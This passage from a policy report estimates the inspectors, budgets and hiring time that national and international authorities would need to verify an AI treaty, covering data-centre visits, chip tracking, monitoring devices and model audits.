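| Checking chips | 25 | 250 | 25 |
| Tracing cables | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Comparing logs with power records | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 275 | 35 |

The average tracked site has a capacity of 159 MW, about a fifth of Abilene's. Verifying it still takes 35 person-days, because the chip sample is the same size and accounts for most of the work.

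All the times are guesses, and the one for checking chips affects the totals most. If inspectors had to shut down and open each server, a pair might check only six chips a day, and the chip checks in the first column would take 100 person-days instead of 25. If they could query the chips electronically and trusted the results, the same checks might take a day or two. Even the 35 person-days for an average site is three times the length of an average chemical industry inspection.

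### Person-days for all sites

Travelling inspectors spend 35 to 50 days a year in the field, judging by the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. Inspectors who live near a data centre could work there about 200 days a year. At that rate, staffing one post around the clock takes about 5.5 people.

| Arrangement | 99 tracked sites | About 470 sites |
|---|---|---|
| One visit a year | 3,465 person-days; 69 to 99 inspectors | 16,450 person-days; 329 to 470 inspectors |
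| Four visits a year | 13,860 person-days; 277 to 396 inspectors | 65,800 person-days; 1,316 to 1,880 inspectors |
| One permanent post per site | about 540 inspectors | about 2,600 inspectors |

These numbers leave out support staff and the national officials who would escort the visitors. Even without them, one visit a year to the tracked sites would take at least twice as many people as the 23 to 30 estimated for auditing 15 models a year.

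Keeping inspectors on site permanently takes only one and a half to two times as many people as quarterly visits, because resident inspectors lose little time to travel. It also prevents a developer from running banned work between visits. But one person can't watch a large site. Abilene's total power and Epoch AI's estimate of the power per building suggest that it has about eight buildings, so a post in every building would take 44 people. An inspector in a server hall can see whether anyone moves chips or cables, but not what the chips are calculating.

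States may also refuse to host foreigners permanently at military or other secret sites. The draft treaty's lighter procedures for sensitive sites might persuade them, but the draft acknowledges that other states could see these procedures as unfair.

Funding inspections would be much easier than finding 300 engineers who know large chip clusters and will work for an inspector's pay. At €10,000 per field day, the rough cost at the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, annual visits to the 99 sites would cost about €35m, close to what the OPCW spends on verification. Quarterly visits would cost about €139m, close to the IAEA's regular safeguards budget. Epoch AI puts the cost of building an AI data centre at $38bn per gigawatt, or nearly $600bn for the 99 sites. A year of quarterly visits would cost less than 0.03 per cent of that.

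### Finding hidden chips

Inspectors can detect missing declared chips by checking a random sample from the register. This does not detect chips that nobody declared, so inspectors also have to find undeclared buildings or track chips from the factory.

Epoch AI uses the first method as an outsider. It searches satellite images for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. It then checks permits and company statements. The images can also show whether equipment is running. At Alibaba's Zhangbei site in December 2025, some cooling fans had snow in them, which suggested that they were off.

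Images reveal much less about the chips inside. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu from 97,000 H100e to 53,000 because it had revised its view of which chips were there. The estimated power hardly changed. Even the power estimates have a sizeable margin of error. About 80 per cent are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

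Small sites are the bigger problem. A run of 10²⁷ calculations would need about 150 MW, which is hard to conceal, but one of 10²⁵ would need only 1.5 MW and could fit in a corner of an ordinary commercial data centre. SpaceXAI's cluster in Atlanta has over 12,000 chips but uses only 17 MW in a building it shares with other tenants, so its cooling equipment is indistinguishable from theirs. Epoch AI based its chip count on documents the press had found, not on images.

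Inspectors would therefore have to track the chips. Smuggling to China despite American export controls shows how difficult that is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's computing power, and 400 times what a training run of 10²⁵ calculations would need. By the paper's middle estimate, investigators and journalists had detected only a quarter of the diverted chips.

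The successes came largely from comparing records, as a treaty register would. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia's count at the company's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Investigators can use the difference as a lead, though it does not prove smuggling. Trade data can also provide leads. China recorded $3.8bn of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6bn of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

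New chips should be easier to track under a treaty, because a few companies design most of them and would have to report every serial number. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests inspecting chip factories too. Inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. They could also examine a sample of chips during production. Chips sold before the treaty would still be hard to account for. Most sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 per cent interval that spans a factor of two, so outsiders could not notice a few thousand missing chips from sales totals alone.

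The search for hidden chips might need a fairly small team. If analysts spent five person-days on each of 500 leads a year, and inspectors spent ten person-days on site for each of the 50 leads they followed up, the work would take 13 to 17 analysts and 10 to 14 inspectors. Intelligence services would have to supply many of the leads, and nobody could say how many chips the team had missed.

### What monitoring hardware could take over

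Monitoring tools would be most useful for the third check, on what the chips are doing, because visiting inspectors are worst at it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several:

| Tool | Work it could take over | Main difficulty | Staff still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Reading identifiers; reporting what the chip ran | The owner can tamper with the chip | Specialists to test sample chips and manage encryption keys |
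| Devices on network cables | Watching for training across many chips | Fast connections carry huge amounts of secret data | Technicians to install devices and check seals |
| Power and other physical sensors | Comparing declared computing with energy use | Different work can use similar power | Analysts to follow up discrepancies |
| Rerunning part of the declared work | Checking that a developer's records are true | Results may differ slightly on different machines | Engineers to run a secure test centre |

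None of these is ready to replace inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concluded in July 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against serious attacks. The draft treaty, from later that year, also described research on AI verification as being at an early stage. Ordinary power meters and network equipment already exist, but a treaty needs versions that a hostile state cannot fool and that do not leak a developer's secrets. Shavit's scheme depends on solving a new variant of "proof of learning", the problem of proving that a given training run produced a given model.

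Security features could spread quickly once they were ready. At the current rate of growth, chips sold after a design change would make up 62 per cent of the world's AI computing power after one year and 85 per cent after two. Older chips would still need devices attached to them, and new ones might too if China did not trust the features in American chips or the US did not trust those in Huawei's.

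Attaching the devices would be a large one-off job. At Abilene's density, the 99 sites would have about 107,000 racks. If each rack needed one device and a technician could install four a day, the work would take about 134 technicians one year.

After that, an average site would have about 1,080 devices to maintain. If 2 per cent failed each year and each replacement took one person-day, repairs would take 22 person-days. Inspectors would also have to check the seals for tampering. By the same sampling formula, checking 298 seals gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting tampering with 1 per cent of them. At 30 seals a day, four such visits a year would take 40 person-days. Another 50 person-days of office work would let analysts spend half a day on each of 100 alerts. For all 99 sites, this comes to 150 to 210 people, well under half of the 540 needed for permanent posts.

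False alarms could cancel out this saving. If every device raised one false alert a year, an average site would produce about 1,080 alerts, and the total staff needed would rise to between 390 and 530 people. AI agents could sort many of the alerts, but a person would have to look at any that might lead to an accusation against a state. An inspectorate would therefore want to know the false alarm rate before buying 107,000 devices.

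Even with good monitoring, some banned work would be harder to detect than training. According to the draft treaty, it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 its drafters considered this a minor problem, because models were not yet capable enough to contribute much to such research. Companies now use AI to help build their next models, so inspectors would have to distinguish a model doing AI research from one answering customers, possibly on the same chips.

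Until tools can do that, switching the chips off needs the fewest inspectors. Inspectors could seal the power supply, check the seals occasionally and watch by satellite for heat from the cooling equipment. But nearly $600bn of data centres at the 99 sites would stand idle, and the draft treaty is meant to let chips stay in use so that the world can benefit from them.

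## Which states could staff a treaty authority

A country with many frontier developers would need about 16 technical staff to check declarations under an AI treaty. It would need about 76 to inspect its data centres and audit its models every year, and about 190 to keep engineers permanently at its largest sites. A country that only hosts large data centres would need 3 to 15, and one with no developers or large data centres would need two. By headcount, the UK already has enough people for any of these treaties, but the US has enough only to check declarations.

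### Three possible treaties

Under a declarations treaty, companies would report their chips and models, and the authority would check most reports on paper. It would visit a tenth of the large data centres each year, with a minimum of one, and fully audit only models that were clearly new. Under an audit treaty, it would visit every large site once a year and audit every frontier model. Under a presence treaty, it would also keep one engineer on duty around the clock at each of the largest sites, and its model audits would take twice as long.

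| Work | Declarations treaty | Audit treaty | Presence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point, chip imports, small owners | 350 person-days a year | 350 | 350 |
| Declarations from each large site | 10 a year | 10 | 10 |
| Visit to a large site | 35 on site, a tenth of sites | 35 on site, every site | 35 on site, sites without a permanent post |
| Permanent post | None | None | 1,095 a year |
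| Each frontier model | 150 if new, 40 if an update | 300 | 600 |

The figures for visits and models come from the earlier estimates. The 350 person-days equal two full-time jobs, in line with the OPCW's view that one or two people can be enough for a small authority. The ten person-days for declarations are a guess. The visits take the same number of national staff whether those staff check the chips themselves or accompany international inspectors one to one.

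One person provides 175 days of office work a year, 50 days of site visits or 200 days at a permanent post. The example of a state with many developers has 12 new frontier models a year and 70 large sites, which is roughly the American position. Under the audit treaty, its technical staff would be

(350 + 700 + 3,600) / 175 + 2,450 / 50 = 27 + 49 = 76

The host state has five large sites and no frontier developers. Under the presence treaty, the developer state has permanent posts at 20 sites, and the host state has them at two.

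| Technical staff needed | Declarations treaty | Audit treaty | Presence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many developers | 16 | 76 | 192 |
| Data centres only | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With one support employee for every one or two technical staff, the 76 would become an authority of 113 to 151 people.

Site visits would occupy 49 of the 76 staff, and auditing models about 21. The developer state would therefore need more people who know chips, cables and server halls than people who know how to test AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible with today's technology, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Quarterly visits would be less likely to miss a short training run, but they would raise the total from 76 to 223, more than the presence treaty requires.

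These figures exclude serious breach investigations. A single investigation of 500 to 640 person-days would occupy three or four people for a year, which is more than the whole technical staff of a two-person office.

### If the assumptions are wrong

The weakest assumptions are the time needed for each model audit and site visit, and the number of large sites. The table shows how many technical staff the audit treaty would need if these assumptions were half or double the values above.

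| Assumption | Many developers: half | Many developers: double | Data centres only: half | Data centres only: double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 person-days per model audit | 65 | 96 | 6 | 6 |
| 35 person-days per site visit | 51 | 125 | 4 | 9 |
| 70 or 5 large sites | 49 | 129 | 4 | 10 |
| All three | 27 | 247 | 3 | 17 |

A host state would need only a small office even if all three assumptions were too low by half. How many people the developer state would need is much less certain, mostly because of the data centres. If the treaty also covered the smaller sites that Epoch AI does not track, and these were spread across countries as the large ones are, the developer state would need about 275 people.

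The number of staff needed for the presence treaty depends most on the number of posts. A second post at each of the largest sites would add about 110 people in the developer state and 11 in the host. If all 20 sites were as big as Stargate Abilene, with a post in each of eight buildings, the posts alone would need nearly 900 people.

### Technical bodies in the host states

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia have each put a central body in charge of AI, but none is known to have a team that tests frontier models or inspects chips.

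The UAE announced its new authority for AI and data on 14 June 2026. It combines AI oversight, digital government and data regulation, and reports to the Cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Its tasks include setting standards, giving technical advice and making sure federal bodies comply, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*. A treaty authority would also need power over private data centre operators. The new body may inherit engineers from the digital government services it absorbs, but the number is unknown.

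Saudi Arabia has by far the largest organisation, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA). Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at SDAIA?* (2025) estimates that it had about 5,600 staff in September 2025. Most of them probably run government data systems, so the total is a poor measure of SDAIA's ability to test AI. But a host state would need 15 technical people under the presence treaty, which is less than 0.3 per cent of SDAIA's staff, and SDAIA could probably find some of the engineers internally.

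SDAIA also has some of the legal role. A Cabinet resolution made it the main authority for regulating, developing and overseeing AI (Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*). Its draft policy would require testing, and the public consultation closed in May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation*). The resolution creates a conflict of interest, because SDAIA would inspect an industry it is supposed to build up.

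Malaysia's new safety institute, MY-AISafe, is meant to help regulators evaluate AI risks, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. It is one of six functions of AI Malaysia, a government corporation that the prime minister launched on 28 July 2026 and that also promotes AI. The corporation says it will attract specialists more easily than the government office it replaced. A planned AI law would create a central authority and keep existing sector regulators, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026).

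Malaysia's 2026 budget gave its old AI office RM18.1m, about $4.5m at RM4 to the dollar, according to the state news agency Bernama. That would be enough for a host state's authority under the audit treaty, which would have 9 to 12 staff, including support. They would cost $1.5m to $2.1m a year at the EU AI Office's rate of $172,000 per post. The AI office's budget is tiny next to the data centre investment Malaysia attracted between 2021 and 2023, which was about RM115bn.

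### Which states have enough people

The next table compares these needs with actual technical staff. Some countries fall between the three types, so the UK and the EU appear as hosts with one frontier developer that releases four models a year. China appears with six models and ten large sites, in line with its tenth of the AI computing power sold since 2022. These figures are guesses about each country's future obligations, so small differences between the columns mean little.

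| State or body | Technical staff today | Declarations treaty | Audit treaty | Presence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (CAISI) | About 25 | 16 | 76 | 192 |
| China | Unknown | 6 | 20 | 44 |
| UK (AISI) | About 100 | 5 | 13 | 29 |
| EU (AI Office) | About 30 | 5 | 13 | 29 |
| Japan (J-AISI) | About 10 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| South Korea | Unknown; about 30 staff planned in all | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Singapore, India | Unknown | 3 | 6 | 15 |
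| Saudi Arabia (SDAIA) | Unknown; about 5,600 staff in all | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| UAE, Malaysia | Unknown | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| State with no frontier compute | Usually none | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The UK and the EU would have enough staff for all three treaties if their other duties stopped, although the EU would have nobody to spare under the presence treaty. Japan would have enough for the audit treaty. The US could check declarations with nine people left over. China may well belong in this group too, since several of its laboratories test models.

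These bodies would still have the wrong mix of skills. CAISI's 25 technical staff could just about audit 12 models a year, but the US would need another 55 people to check declarations and visit sites. The UK's gap is much smaller, because about seven of its 13 people would audit models and it would need only half a dozen for chips and data centres. HM Treasury is funding chip design work in Edinburgh, which might help the UK find them.

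Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Malaysia have the money but no known team. India probably belongs with them. Its present budget for safe AI, about $480,000 a year, would pay for only three engineers at European rates, but its government could afford six. The US also has the money, but it has no known team for anything stricter than a declarations treaty. South Korea and Singapore have testers and may need only a few hardware engineers.

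Most other states have neither a team nor a budget for one. This is less of a problem because most of them would have very little to inspect.

### Is a tiny office enough?

A country with no frontier compute has no large sites to inspect and no frontier models to audit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that any data centre inspections should concentrate on the largest clusters, which only a few countries have. Requiring every government to hire AI specialists would also waste scarce expertise. If 180 states each hired two, they would need 360 specialists, over twice as many as AISI, CAISI, the EU AI Office and J-AISI have together. In a country without frontier compute, a customs official and a telecoms engineer could do most of the treaty work instead.

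Owners might move their chips to wherever supervision was weakest. Malaysian and Chinese records of the server trade differ, which shows that large quantities can already cross borders without the two governments recording them consistently.

How serious this is depends on the treaty's limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and allowing no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed earlier, about 160 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁴ calculations in 90 days. They would cost roughly $5m and use about 0.15 MW, so almost any country could host them. A run of 10²⁷ calculations in the same time would need a thousand times as many chips and about 150 MW, and even an office with two staff would notice a data centre of that size.

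According to the draft treaty, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a cluster 27 times smaller could do the same work, and many more countries would have clusters worth inspecting. The draft would restrict research partly for this reason.

A tiny office seems enough under a treaty that limits only very large training runs, if customs officers report chip imports and the law lets foreign inspectors in at short notice. Under the strict draft treaty, it would be enough only if someone else could quickly send more inspectors.

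### Borrowing and sharing staff

Secondment is the quickest way to get staff. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on experts lent by governments. An AISI specialist at the top of the pay scale costs about $222,000 a year including pension, so ten would cost $2.2m. But AISI would lose a tenth of its technical capacity, and its specialists test models, whereas a host state mostly needs hardware engineers. Seconded staff may also remain loyal to their own governments. After allegations that American intelligence had used the Iraq commission for spying, the UN hired the successor commission's inspectors as its own employees.

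Neighbouring countries could instead share a team. Brazil and Argentina have done this for nuclear inspections since 1991, with each country's inspectors checking the other's plants. South-East Asia could build on the AI safety network that its leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up, described in MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025).

If four host states with five large sites each shared their site work under the audit treaty, they would need a team of about 15, costing $2.6m a year at the EU AI Office's rate or $6.6m at AISI's. Sharing would save few posts, because the number of visits stays the same and each country still needs its own contact point. The advantage is that a team of 15, unlike a team of four, can include specialists in networks, chip tampering and activity logs. The main weakness is that the members compete for data centre investment and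 might agree to be lenient with one another's operators.

### Private auditors and industry fees

Many governments have long authorised private technical organisations, called classification societies, to survey ships on their behalf. Private AI auditors could work under a similar licence. At $1m or more for an audit that includes some of a developer's internal records, auditing 12 models would cost at least $12m a year. Employing 21 auditors and their support staff at AISI's cost per head would cost $14m to $18m, so using private auditors might save little or nothing.

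Shipowners choose and pay the societies that survey their ships, which gives the surveyors a reason to be lenient. To avoid this, a treaty authority could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a common fund. It would still need its own staff to tell good audits from bad ones, and the same few specialists might be working for several governments at once.

The industry could pay for the fund. The EU already charges very large online platforms a yearly supervisory fee, capped at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. A cap based on profit would work badly for AI developers. Anthropic would pay nothing, because it lost $104bn in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2bn (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). A fee of 0.2 per cent of that revenue would have raised $66m, enough to run the 151-person authority described above for a year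 at AISI's cost per head.

Fees would almost completely solve the money problem in states with AI developers, but would do little for states without them. They would also make the authority's income depend on the companies it inspects, so its income would fall if it ordered a large developer to stop selling a model. Depending on payment in kind, such as model credits, would also make it harder for the authority to be strict with the donors. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is to receive up to £200m of such credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

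### A larger international inspectorate

National authorities could be much smaller if the international inspectorate did the checking, as the IAEA and OPCW do, and national staff only escorted the inspectors. With one escort for every five inspectors, the developer state would need 36 technical staff under the audit treaty instead of 76, and a host state would need three instead of six. Inspecting the developer state's 70 sites once a year would cost the inspectorate about €25m at €10,000 per field day.

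A single shared inspectorate would suit small countries best. It could hire from all over the world, whereas many national bodies have citizenship or residence rules, and it could send a full team to a state whose own office has two people.

The inspectorate's weaknesses are mostly political. Members may pay late, as the OPCW's do, and the largest powers may not trust the results. The superintelligence draft treaty therefore includes special provisions for the US and China to verify compliance independently. Both countries would then want their own large teams and would compete with the inspectorate for the same engineers.

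### The pay gap

Anthropic spends an average of $106,920 a month on each employee, or $1.28m a year. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.7bn on staff in the third quarter of 2026, of which about $1.1bn was equity. Without equity, the average across 5,300 employees is about $450,000 a year in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax.

| Employer | Yearly cost per employee | Anthropic's average as a multiple |
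|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, including equity | $1.28m | 1 |
| Anthropic, excluding equity | $450,000 | |
| AISI, top technical level with pension | $222,000 | 5.8 |
| CAISI, average new post | $200,000 | 6.4 |
| EU AI Office, contract staff and secondees | $119,000 | 10.8 |

Excluding equity, the average Anthropic employee costs only about twice as much as one of AISI's best-paid specialists. Equity accounts for most of the gap, and its value can fall. Anthropic's average includes people who do not work on AI research, so the gap for the best researchers is larger.

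A government could afford to match these costs for a small team. Paying 76 people $1.28m each would cost about $98m a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on its staff in five days. Civil service pay rules and public opinion are more serious obstacles than the money. Even very high pay doesn't guarantee that people stay. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1bn.

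A treaty authority would not need to pay most of its staff such salaries. Network engineers and data centre technicians are far more common than people who can test frontier models, and few engineers or technicians receive million-dollar offers. The pay gap is most serious for the 21 or so model auditors in a developer state.

A strict treaty might make qualified technical staff easier to find. The superintelligence draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research it would restrict. If it took effect, many of them would need other work, and they could recognize a banned project.

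### How long it would take

A new employee would probably become useful 8 to 15 months after the job is advertised. This allows three to six months for recruitment, two to six for security clearance and three for training, which is about how long the OPCW trains new inspectors. The recruitment and clearance figures are guesses.

Security clearance can rule people out as well as delay them. One advertisement from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reposted in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, requires at least two years' residence in the UK and a willingness to undergo deeper vetting. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for work on controlling future AI agents requires only a basic check before appointment, and the institute may consider applicants of any nationality. Treaty inspectors would probably need the stricter kind of clearance, because they would see several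 companies' secrets and perhaps military sites.

Seconded staff can arrive sooner than new hires. Japan's Cabinet Office began asking ministries for secondees in mid-February 2026 and wanted them in place between April and July. But they were already civil servants, and most of their planned jobs were not technical.

A host state could therefore have its six technical staff within about a year. A large authority would also be limited by how many people it could hire each year. AISI took nearly two years to recruit its first 90 specialists, or about 45 a year. At that pace, the US would need 14 months to go from 25 technical staff to 76. Including the wait for the first recruits, it would take about two years.

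Reaching 192 staff would take nearly four years if nobody left. If a quarter of the staff left each year, an authority that hired 45 people a year could never grow beyond 180. The US would have to recruit faster than AISI did or keep people longer. Both might be easier with hardware engineers.

The EU's experience suggests that legislation could take just as long, though a government could recruit while its parliament debated the law. An international inspectorate might take longer still. The IAEA did not settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

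The resident engineers under the presence treaty would take the longest to hire, and monitoring hardware might replace many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that tools that use chip activity to distinguish types of computing could be feasible in under two years, although mass-producing the equipment might take months to years. A government that expected such tools to work could offer the engineers fixed-term contracts.
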